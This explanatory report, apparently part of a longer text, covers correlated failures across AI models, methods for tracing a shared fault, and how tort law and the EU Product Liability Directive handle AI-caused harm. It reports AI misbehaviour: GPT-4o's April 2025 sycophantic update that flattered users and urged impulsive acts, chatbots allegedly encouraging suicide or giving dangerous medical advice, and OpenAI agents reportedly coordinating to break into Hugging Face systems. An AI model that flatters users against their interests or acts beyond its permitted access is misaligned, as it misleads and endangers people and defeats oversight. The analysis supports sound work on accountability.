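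The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) adds more duties. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must look for standard provenance data in the content they distribute, show it to users and avoid knowingly removing it where technically feasible. Sites that offer generative AI systems for download must not knowingly offer any that lack the required disclosures. This could bring more open-weight image generators under the marking rules, though it can't stop people from modifying a copy after they download it. From 1 January 2028, makers of new cameras and other recording devices must offer a similar hidden disclosure for authentic recordings.

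## Telling a shared fault from separate failures

A popular model can appear in most of a set of similar failures because many products use it, so an investigator who finds it there can't conclude that it caused them. The case may also be difficult enough that products built on different models fail on it too.

### How failures come to be shared

The simplest explanation is that the products share a model and repeat its errors. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term **algorithmic monoculture** for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term is borrowed from farming, where one disease can destroy a crop that every farmer grows.

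Kleinberg and Raghavan's main result is that monoculture can do harm even when the algorithm works well. In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or use a more accurate ranking from a single vendor. If both use the vendor's ranking, the firm that chooses second gets the vendor's second choice. If both use their own recruiters, the second firm ranks the candidates independently and may pick a good one whom the first firm overlooked. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, both firms can have good reason to choose the vendor and still hire worse people on average than if neither had. An investigator who compared the algorithm with human recruiters at one firm would find nothing wrong with it.

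Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extend the term to systems that merely share components, such as training data. They measure the effect by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if three employers each wrongly reject 20 percent of good applicants and their errors are independent, all three would reject 0.8 percent of them. If all three actually reject 4 percent, the ratio is 5.

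In their experiments, sharing training data reliably raised this ratio. Sharing a foundation model (a general model that developers adapt to many tasks) had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. Failures were more alike when developers trained only a simple classifier on top of the unchanged model than when they fine-tuned it. Two products built on the same model therefore won't necessarily share its faults to the same degree.

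Models from rival companies can also share faults. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) lists overlapping training data, near-identical designs and similar training methods among the reasons. Another is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another and may copy its weaknesses along with its skills.

Some cases are hard for everyone. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) with 48 programs written by AI agents, using various models and three programming languages. Out of a million test inputs, 429 caused at least two programs to fail, compared with about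 115 expected from independent failures. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They drew the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, which can be much smaller. The AI models may have learned this mistake from shared training data, but the human programmers also had trouble with the geometry.

### How often different models make the same mistake

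*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for random guessing among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models, it was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent for random guessing.

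Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Agreement that high would justify using the methods in the previous section to test whether one model derives from the other.

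Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 percent expected from random rankings. Not all of these exclusions were errors, because 20 perfectly accurate employers filling the same job would all interview the same quarter and exclude the other 75 percent. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that monoculture makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere.

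Models may also agree often because some questions are harder than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from both leaderboards to account for this. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

But this correction can hide a real shared fault. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost independent, because the method treated any question they all got wrong as hard. The similarity emerged only when the researchers added models from other companies. An investigator therefore needs a varied comparison group. On the larger leaderboard, the models still formed clusters that seemed to reflect who had built them and what they were built from, so Jo and colleagues concluded that some monoculture was real.

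In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a warning sign of shared failures that doesn't require test questions with known answers. They used file compression on pairs of replies from 38 models to measure how much structure the replies shared. Models whose replies had less in common also tended to share fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of test questions, even after allowing for ability and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was modest, at −0.22, so the method is better for choosing which models to compare than for proving a common fault.

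Pairwise comparisons also underestimate how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent, while a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. Chen explains the gap with a "common shock", a type of problem that defeats every model at once. If a share π of problems are of this type, and each of *m* models independently fails on a share *a* of the rest, then:

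share of problems on which all models fail = π + (1 − π) × *a*ᵐ

With π at 5 percent and *a* at 20 percent, each model fails on 24 percent of problems. Ten independent models with that failure rate would all fail on fewer than one in a million problems. With the common shock, all ten fail on 5 percent of problems, and adding more models hardly reduces that figure.

When every model fails, the cause is most likely something about the case, though the marking may also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample appeared to get wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and flaws in the test caused some of this agreement.

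### Ten failures on one question

Suppose 40 hospitals each have an AI assistant that answers questions about drug doses, and each assistant gets 5 percent of a set of test questions wrong. On one question, about a child with kidney disease, ten assistants recommend the same dangerous dose.

If the assistants fail independently, an average of two will fail on any given question. The chance that ten or more will fail is:

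P(10 or more) = Σ C(40, *k*) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 10 to 40

Here C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* assistants out of 40. The answer is about 0.00002, or 1 in 48,000.

The investigator also has to account for how many questions they searched. Among 200 questions, the chance of finding at least one with ten or more failures is about 0.4 percent, so coincidence is still a poor explanation. Among 10,000 questions, the chance is about 19 percent, so finding one would be only mildly surprising.

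A result that rules out coincidence shows that the failures depend on something in common, but that could be the difficulty of the question rather than a shared model. If one question in ten is hard, and every assistant gets 32 percent of the hard questions wrong and 2 percent of the others, the overall failure rate is still 5 percent. But on a hard question, ten or more of the 40 assistants will fail 87 percent of the time, even if they all use unrelated models.

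Now suppose that 12 of the 40 assistants use model M, and all ten failures are among those 12. If the choice of model made no difference, we would expect about three of the ten failures to be among assistants using M, and the chance of all ten being there would be about 1 in 13 million. General difficulty no longer explains the pattern, because the 28 assistants using other models all answered correctly.

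Model M is now a reasonable suspect, but the ten assistants may share something else. Suppose they all look up doses in the same drug database, which none of the other 30 uses. The database could contain the wrong dose. To separate the two explanations, the investigator can change one component at a time and ask the question again:

| Model M with a different database | A different model with the same database | Likely source |
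|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Model M |
| Right | Wrong | The database |
| Right | Right | The combination |
| Wrong | Wrong | Both, or something else they share |

Even if the fault is in model M, it may not come from the base model, meaning the network before the developer trains it to behave as an assistant. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared two versions of Meta's Llama that shared a base model but differed in later training. The newer version was about a tenth as likely to agree with a user's false statement. Products built directly on the base model might therefore need a different repair, or none.

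### Finding the common cause

Engineers call the search for a shared source of failure **common-cause analysis**. For AI products, it begins with a map of which model version each deployment used and when, along with each product's instructions, filters, databases and hosting company. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of 705 failures reported by users of open-source models, attributes the main reliability problems to configuration and deployment, not flaws in the models. Ready-made products may have fewer such problems, since their users don't install the models themselves. But *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes faults that cause the software between a product and a model to corrupt an answer while reporting that the request succeeded. Several products that use the same software could then appear to share a faulty model.

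The investigator can then compare failure rates between deployments on the suspect model and deployments on others, but the cases need to be similar. Suppose that every model fails on 14 percent of hard cases and 2 percent of easy ones. If half the cases at model M's hospitals are hard, M will fail on 8 percent overall. If only one in six is hard at the other hospitals, the other models will fail on 4 percent. Model M will look twice as bad only because its hospitals have a larger share of hard cases.

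Replaying the failing inputs avoids this problem, because every model gets the same case. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so one replay isn't enough. If model M gave a wrong dose in 17 of 20 runs and three other models each gave none in 20, that would be strong evidence against M. The replay should also preserve the original format. When Chen gave models 79 science questions with multiple-choice answers, there was no question that every model failed. Without the answer choices, there were ten.

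Replaying a conversation is only useful if the model is still the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested GPT-5 through OpenAI's API in October 2025 and compared the results with a similar test from August. The balance between the model's good and bad behaviour had reversed. An investigator who replays a conversation months later may therefore clear a model that was at fault, unless the developer can supply the original version.

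Updates, rollbacks and outages can serve as natural experiments when they change the model for some users and not others. Suppose 20 hospitals receive a new version of a model on 1 June, and 20 similar hospitals keep the old one for another month. Errors rise from 50 to 90 per 1,000 answers in the first group and from 50 to 60 in the second. Something that affected all the hospitals, such as an unusual run of patients, probably accounts for 10 of the 40 extra errors per 1,000 in the first group, which leaves about 30 for the update. If the developer then restores the old version and the excess disappears, any other explanation would have to fit the timing of both the rise and the fall.

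Outages provide weaker evidence, because people often stop using a product when it fails. They are most useful as evidence when products switch automatically to a backup model. If such a product's errors per 1,000 answers fall during the outage and rise again afterwards, the usual model probably contributed to the errors.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This tendency to please people at the expense of honesty or good advice is called sycophancy.

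OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated pre-release tests, none of which specifically measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later said this was "the wrong call". The warning was more definite in a New York Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, a technology news site. The investigation reported that the team responsible for the model's tone had found it too sycophantic, but that managers preferred it because users in the trial returned more often.

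By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT gives the model. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday.

This case is unusually well suited to common-cause analysis because the version, the release dates and the rollback are all known, and the developer has acknowledged that the update made the model more sycophantic. The staggered rollback also created a short natural experiment, since free and paying users were on different versions for part of a day. Anyone with the conversation records could check whether sycophantic replies fell first among free users. They would have to allow for Sunday's change of instructions, which affected behaviour before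 the rollback began.

The evidence of harm is much weaker. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which it supplied. This shows that the model could give a dangerous reply, but the user wasn't ill. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that such conversations can "cause distress" and mentions that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but it doesn't estimate how many were distressed.

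The New York Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, as The Decoder also reports. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't simply be attributed to the April update, because some of the trouble began before it and may have continued after the rollback. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the investigation, reports that OpenAI's leaders received a wave of emails in March from people having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT.

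To estimate the update's effect, an investigator would need dated cases and a normal rate to compare them with. Suppose one user in a million normally has a crisis each week. Among 500 million users, that would be about 286 crises in four days. If the update doubled the rate, there would be about 571, and a complete count would easily reveal the difference. But if only 1 percent of crises became public, the investigator would expect about three public cases without the update and six with it. Even without any increase, six or more would appear about 7 percent of the time. A crisis might also begin in those four days and reach a hospital weeks later. An investigator can reasonably conclude that the update caused many bad replies, but can't tell from public evidence how many people it injured.

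### When several agents produce the failure

All these tests are meant to find a faulty component. But a harm sometimes comes from the way several AI agents respond to each other, even when each agent's output looks sensible on its own.

Two petrol stations might each use an AI agent to set prices. One agent charges 2 percent more than its rival because its station has a better location. The other undercuts it by 1 percent to attract drivers. Each round of changes multiplies the price by 1.02 × 0.99, or about 1.01. After 50 rounds, petrol that started at €1.70 a litre costs about €2.77. If an investigator replays any single decision, the agent will appear to have followed a reasonable instruction.

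Real cases are usually harder to classify. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, mention pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other and raised prices without explicit agreement. They also cite the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading systems reacted to each other and shares lost almost a trillion dollars in value within minutes. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, warn that knowing the properties of individual agents may not be enough to predict such behaviour.

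The investigator therefore has to replay the whole interaction, replacing one agent at a time. If the petrol price rises whichever models the stations use, the pricing instructions are the likely cause. If it rises only when model M is involved, M contributes something the other models don't. If it rises only when both stations use M, that would be a form of monoculture. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a similar risk in financial markets, where AI traders' shared behaviour doesn't average out as it would if they acted independently.

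One model can drive most of the activity even when many agents are involved. Shivam (2026) reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated across separate test runs and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One internal research model drove most of that activity, according to Underhill (2026) in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*.

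Replaying an interaction requires records from every agent, and different companies may hold those records. Fernández Ashman and colleagues object that the EU's draft guidance on serious incidents assumes that one system causes each incident. Under that assumption, the two petrol stations' suppliers could each examine their own agents, find no malfunction and report nothing.

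## Proving that the model caused the harm

An investigator may trace a dangerous reply to one version of one model and still not know whether the reply changed what happened to the person who read it. Courts have several tests for deciding this, and two cases help show how the tests differ.

Adam Raine, a teenager, died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, and his family is suing OpenAI in California. Ramakrishnan reports in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the family alleges the chatbot encouraged him and that OpenAI rushed the model to market over the objections of some safety researchers. OpenAI responds that it tested the model thoroughly and alleges that Raine had a pre-existing mental illness. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five similar suits in January 2026, before any trial, and Tech Justice Law, which represents families, filed three more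 against OpenAI in October.

In the other case, which is hypothetical, a criminal uses a chatbot to write a message that appears to come from a bank's security team. A woman believes the message and sends him her savings of £40,000.

### Tests of factual cause

Under the **but-for test**, a defendant's conduct causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. OpenAI can use Raine's alleged illness to argue that he would have died anyway. But even if he was ill, the chatbot's encouragement passes the test if he would have survived without it, because a harm can have more than one necessary cause. In the fraud case, the developer would argue that the criminal could have written the message himself.

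A negligence claim requires a narrower comparison, because the careless part of the defendant's conduct must have caused the harm. If OpenAI's fault was too little testing, the family must show that more testing would have led to a safer model, or to no release, and that Raine would then have lived. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that AI models are too opaque for most victims to prove this, so developers should be liable without fault. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, argues instead that AI systems only mediate harm, and that the main difficulty is connecting it to the conduct of the many people who built and used them.

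Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that courts already relax the rules when strict proof would defeat a whole category of deserving claims. If a manufacturer failed to warn of a danger, for example, many American courts let the jury presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court went further, holding that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. That inference would help Raine's family if they can show that OpenAI was careless about the risk of its model encouraging suicide. It would help the defrauded woman less, since criminals impersonated banks long before chatbots existed.

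Courts in many American states, including California, ask whether the conduct was a **substantial factor** in the harm, meaning that it contributed more than trivially. The test is useful when either of two causes would have been enough alone, as when two fires merge and burn down a house. Both fires are substantial factors, even though neither is a but-for cause. The test also suits a death with several contributing causes. However, California's standard jury instructions include an optional sentence under which conduct isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. A judge who uses that sentence brings back most of the but-for test, along with the argument that the criminal could have managed alone.

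English courts sometimes accept proof of a **material contribution to risk** instead of proof that the defendant caused the harm. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer that usually affects the lining of the lungs, after breathing asbestos dust in jobs with several employers. Scientists couldn't determine whose asbestos was responsible. The House of Lords held that each employer was liable if it had wrongfully and materially increased the risk. Later judges kept this exception narrow, partly by requiring the competing causes to work in much the same way.

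An English court would therefore probably not apply *Fairchild* to a death like Raine's, where the rival explanations are a chatbot and an illness. A user would have a better argument if three companies' chatbots had all encouraged them. The defrauded woman might too, if the criminal had used three models and nobody could tell which one wrote the message. Her case also raises the question of how to divide damages among the companies, including by market share, which is covered in the later discussion of responsibility among several companies.

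She has a more basic problem, because she lost only money. Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* describes a draft statement on English law by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts. According to the draft, liability for economic harm generally requires a special relationship between the parties, usually a contract, and she has none with the developer. American negligence law also covers purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances, so in either country her claim could fail before a court considers causation.

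### When a person acts in between

Conduct can cause a harm and still be too remote from it for liability. American courts require a sufficiently close connection, which they call **proximate cause**. This often depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and whether someone's free choice came between the defendant's conduct and the harm.

In the fraud case, that choice was a crime. A deliberate crime often breaks the chain of causation, but not if the defendant's conduct was careless because that crime was likely to follow. Ramakrishnan cites a Florida decision holding that a holder of anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. The comparison fits a model that can help design a weapon much better than one that writes bank messages, because banks send honest messages that look almost the same as the fraudulent ones.

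OpenAI faces this question in a case about the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The claimant alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. This argument is good if he asked ChatGPT ordinary questions about guns but poor if he described his plan.

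Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the victim's own decision, so other people aren't liable for it. They make exceptions for defendants who had the person in their care, such as jailers and hospitals. Raine's family can argue that his death is the kind of harm a safeguard against encouraging suicide is meant to prevent. OpenAI would also find it hard to argue that such deaths are unforeseeable in general, given how many ChatGPT users show warning signs each week.

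A user can also make a fatal decision without meaning to die. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. If she followed the schedule, she was using the advice as anyone would expect, so her decision is unlikely to break the chain of causation. The harder question would be whether she would have stopped taking the medicine anyway.

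### From a group's risk to one person's claim

In these cases the families can at least point to particular conversations. When a harm is more diffuse, a claimant may have little except statistics. The claimant then needs the rates of harm among users and among otherwise similar people who don't use the product, not just a signal from incident reports.

Suppose that 10 million people use a chatbot, and that 15 in every 100,000 of them have a serious mental health crisis within a year. Among similar non-users the rate is 10 in 100,000. The users therefore have 1,500 crises, when 1,000 would be expected, so 500 are excess. The relative risk (RR) is 15/10 = 1.5, and the share of the users' cases that is due to the chatbot is:

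(RR − 1) / RR = 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3

If nothing else distinguishes the 1,500 victims, each has a one-in-three chance of being among the 500 whom the chatbot harmed. Civil courts in America and England generally require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, and the probability exceeds one half only when the relative risk is above 2. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014), a post on an American lawyer's blog, quotes Judge Jack Weinstein's version of this rule from the litigation over Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces used in Vietnam. He required at least a doubling of the disease if claimants relied on epidemiological studies alone. Under that rule, all 1,500 would lose, including the 500 whom the chatbot harmed.

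More detailed evidence can change the result. Suppose that one million of the users talk to the chatbot for hours every day and have 550 of the crises. That is 55 per 100,000, which gives a relative risk of 5.5 and a share of 82 percent. The other nine million have 950 crises, when 900 would be expected, so their share is only about 5 percent. All 550 heavy users who had crises could now win, including about 100 whom the chatbot didn't harm, while the other 950 people would lose, including about 50 whom it did.

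This works only if the heavy users weren't already at higher risk. If their rate would have been 30 per 100,000 without the chatbot, the share of their cases attributable to it falls to 45 percent, and they lose too. Claimants can also use personal evidence, such as a conversation in which the chatbot endorsed a delusion shortly before the crisis, or a medical history with no earlier episodes.

### Why the share may not be a probability

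Greenland and Robins (1988) object to reading the attributable fraction as the chance that an exposure caused one person's illness (*Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*). They distinguish **excess cases**, which would not have occurred during the study period without the exposure, from **etiologic cases**, in which the exposure played any causal part. If the exposure only made someone fall ill earlier in the study period, that person is an etiologic case but not an excess case.

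Their example is a group of people exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, when 18 would have done so without the radiation. The six excess cases are 25 percent of the total. If the radiation gave six people leukaemia and had no effect on the rest, the chance that it caused any given case is also 25 percent. But the radiation may instead have brought every case forward by five years. Six cases that would have occurred just after the 20 years would then occur within them, so the figures would be the same even though the radiation contributed to all 24 cases. Even perfect data on an unexposed group can't show which of these happened, so we would also need to know how the radiation causes the disease.

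The same could be true of the invented chatbot. If it caused the 500 excess crises and also brought forward 400 of the other 1,000, it contributed to 900 of the 1,500, or 60 percent. Every victim would then pass the more-likely-than-not test, although a court might award little for a crisis that came a week early.

Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) replies that researchers can calculate the relative risk separately for different periods after exposure. This would reveal some of the hastening, but Greenland and Robins give an example in which it fails. Suppose that people have a constant death rate and that an exposure halves each person's remaining time. The exposure then doubles their death rate at every moment, so the formula gives 50 percent in every period, even though the exposure shortened every life.

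The formula is also misleading if a product helps some people and harms others. If the chatbot prevented 300 of the expected 1,000 crises and caused 800 new ones, the total would still be 1,500, but the chatbot would have caused 53 percent of them.

If the comparison is fair, then, the true share is at least one third. It could be higher, so a developer can't prove its innocence by showing that the relative risk is below 2. But the claimant has the burden of proof and must offer some evidence that hastening or prevention occurred. Tortini's *Contra Parascandola's Reduction of Specific Causation to Risk* similarly criticizes an argument that draws on Greenland and Robins for assuming that the extra cases exist.

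### Paying each victim a share

**Proportional recovery** would let every victim claim, but would reduce each award in proportion to the probability that the model caused the harm. The table compares this with the usual rule for 10 million users, assuming that each crisis does $300,000 of damage.

| | Relative risk 1.5 | Relative risk 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total cases | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Excess cases | 500 | 1,500 |
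| Each victim's chance | 33% | 60% |
| Damage from excess cases | $150 million | $450 million |
| Developer pays under the usual rule | Nothing | $750 million |
| Developer pays under proportional recovery | $150 million | $450 million |

Under the usual rule, the developer pays too little when the relative risk is below 2 and too much when it is above 2. Under proportional recovery, the developer pays the right total in both cases, which gives it a better incentive to reduce the risk.

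It is much less satisfactory for the victims. At a relative risk of 1.5, everyone receives $100,000. The 500 people whom the chatbot harmed recover a third of their losses, and 1,000 others are compensated for harm it didn't cause. If the chatbot hastened some of those 1,000 people's crises, the total payout is also too low.

The awards would depend heavily on the relative risk, which researchers seldom know precisely. If it could be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.9, the total could be anywhere from $75 million to $213 million. If a product raised a risk by 2 percent, every victim could claim about $6,000 from its maker, but each claim could cost more than that to prove unless the victims could rely on statistical proof for a whole class.

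England briefly tried a version of proportional recovery. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords decided that each employer in a case like *Fairchild* should pay only for its share of the risk. Victims would have lost part of their compensation if any of their other employers had gone out of business, and within three months Parliament restored full compensation for mesothelioma. Proportional recovery is therefore easier to defend as a way of charging companies than as a way of compensating seriously ill people.

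### What a criminal could have done without the model

When someone misuses a model, the but-for test requires a guess about what they would have done without the model. They might have used a search engine or another developer's model, or given up.

The best general evidence comes from trials that measure how much a model adds to people's capabilities, often called uplift. Researchers give some volunteers the model and an internet connection, give others only the internet, and compare how many in each group complete a harmful task or a safe substitute for it. If 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 of 100 succeed without it, the model accounts for a third of the successes in its group, by the same formula as before. But if 28 of 100 succeed with a rival's model, the first model's advantage over the rival accounts for only about 7 percent of those successes.

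A trial like this can establish general causation, at least for similar people and tasks. It can't show that a particular criminal needed the help, because he may be more skilled or persistent than the volunteers. Failure to rule out uplift is even weaker evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That uncertainty was a good reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the models would have helped.

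The choice of comparison matters because if every developer could point to its rivals, nobody would be liable for an ability that all their models shared. Greenland and Robins describe a soldier killed by a machine gun ten seconds before an artillery shell would have killed him. The machine gun still caused his death. The model that a criminal used is like the machine gun, and a model he never opened is like the shell, except that nobody can be sure the unused model would have led to the same harm. A court could reasonably disregard substitutes unless the developer can show that this criminal would probably have used one and succeeded.

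Evidence about a fraudster can help show whether he needed the model. His records may show that he tried to write fraudulent messages before and failed, or that he ran the same fraud for years without AI. If he writes poor English, he may have needed a model, though not necessarily this one. In a negligence case, the court also has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the developer had used reasonable safeguards. If his request looked like ordinary office work, a model with those safeguards might have fulfilled it too.

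The model's effect on the number of victims can be easier to show than its effect on any one message. Suppose a criminal could have written 2,000 scam messages a month alone but wrote 10,000 with the model. If one in every 1,000 succeeds, he has ten victims a month instead of two. Nobody can say which two would have lost their money anyway, but each victim has an 80 percent chance of being one of the other eight. Every victim can therefore pass the but-for test, even though a person could have written any of the messages.

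All of this depends on knowing which model he used. Victims will find this harder to prove for an open-weight model. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse incentive to choose the riskier form of release.

### A malfunction as evidence of carelessness

A negligence claim also requires proof of breach, the developer's failure to take reasonable care, and most of the evidence for this is inside the company. Ramakrishnan proposes a **malfunction doctrine**, under which a claimant who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without further evidence of breach. The doctrine is modelled on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that doesn't ordinarily happen without it. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

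Ramakrishnan suggests defining a malfunction either as behaviour that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or as behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety. He thinks both definitions would include encouraging a user to commit suicide, or confirming a psychotic user's belief that a relative is plotting to murder him. The doctrine would also make claimants less dependent on expert witnesses, who may be hard to find. Many people who test advanced models used to work for the companies that make them, and they still rely on those companies for access.

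One objection is that the public would learn less if claimants didn't have to prove carelessness. Having to prove it gives them a reason to obtain internal documents, and the resulting publicity can deter companies more than the damages do. Ramakrishnan answers that it is unfair to make an injured person bear extra costs for everyone else's benefit. He adds that claimants will look for evidence of bad conduct anyway, since it can increase their damages. The allegations in the Raine case support this.

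A further difficulty is that a single outrageous reply is poor evidence of carelessness when a chatbot has billions of conversations. Suppose that a very careful developer reduces such replies to one in a billion conversations. If its chatbot has two billion conversations a day, it will still produce about two such replies daily. Ramakrishnan argues that an egregious malfunction strongly suggests that the developer either missed a serious risk or knew about it and released the model anyway. His argument is more convincing when the failure is repeated. The weaker version of his doctrine can allow for this difference, because the jury doesn't have to infer carelessness and the developer can present its failure rate.

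The doctrine wouldn't prove causation. Judges are often more lenient about causation when the evidence of breach is strong, as Ramakrishnan notes, but they may be less lenient when the breach itself is only inferred. The doctrine also wouldn't help the defrauded woman much, because a model that writes a polite message on request has worked as intended.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has made both defects and causation easier to prove. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A claimant doesn't have to show carelessness, only that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. (A companion proposal,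 the AI Liability Directive, would have eased proof in claims based on fault, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.)

The European Union's directive *Liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, and its explanatory recitals specify that this includes AI systems and software used over the internet. Under the same recitals, information, such as media files and e-books, is not a product. A developer might therefore argue that dangerous medical advice from a chatbot is only information. The claimant could reply that the defect is in the software that generated the advice, citing a recital that keeps manufacturers liable for products designed with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour. The claimant seems to have the better argument, but a court will have to decide.

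A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to compile new documents, which might include a table of similar complaints by model version.

The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

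- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. This includes a failure to keep logs that the law requires.
- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

The last of these resembles Ramakrishnan's doctrine, but it is stronger, because the court has to presume the defect unless the company disproves it.

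The court must also presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. If technical complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. A claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works internally. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

They build on earlier decisions of the EU's Court of Justice, which Mondaq's *Defective by design* summarises. In a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the court held that a device could be classed as defective because its product group failed unusually often, without proof that the particular device was faulty. In a 2017 case about vaccines, it let national courts infer a defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus.

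It isn't clear how much this would help the 1,500 people in the invented example. If a court found the chatbot defective and agreed that such crises were typical of the defect, it would have to presume that the defect caused all of them. The developer would then use the same statistics to show that two-thirds of the crises would probably have happened anyway. Individual claimants would still do better with evidence from their own conversations.

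The directive's rule on intervening acts is often better for victims than American law. A company's liability isn't reduced when a third party's act also contributed to the damage, although a court may reduce the award if the victim was at fault. The claimant still has to prove that a defect was among the causes, unless the court presumes it.

The rules cover death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that isn't used professionally. They would cover the epilepsy death if it happened in Europe and involved a product within the directive's dates. Discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely economic loss don't support a claim by themselves, so the woman who lost £40,000 would have no remedy under these rules either. The rules also don't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which could exclude some open-weight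 models.

Products already on the market stay under the old 1985 directive. But under the recitals, an update or continuous learning that substantially modifies a product counts as putting a new product on the market, so a chatbot released in November 2026 could come under the new rules with its next major update.

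## Bringing many small claims together

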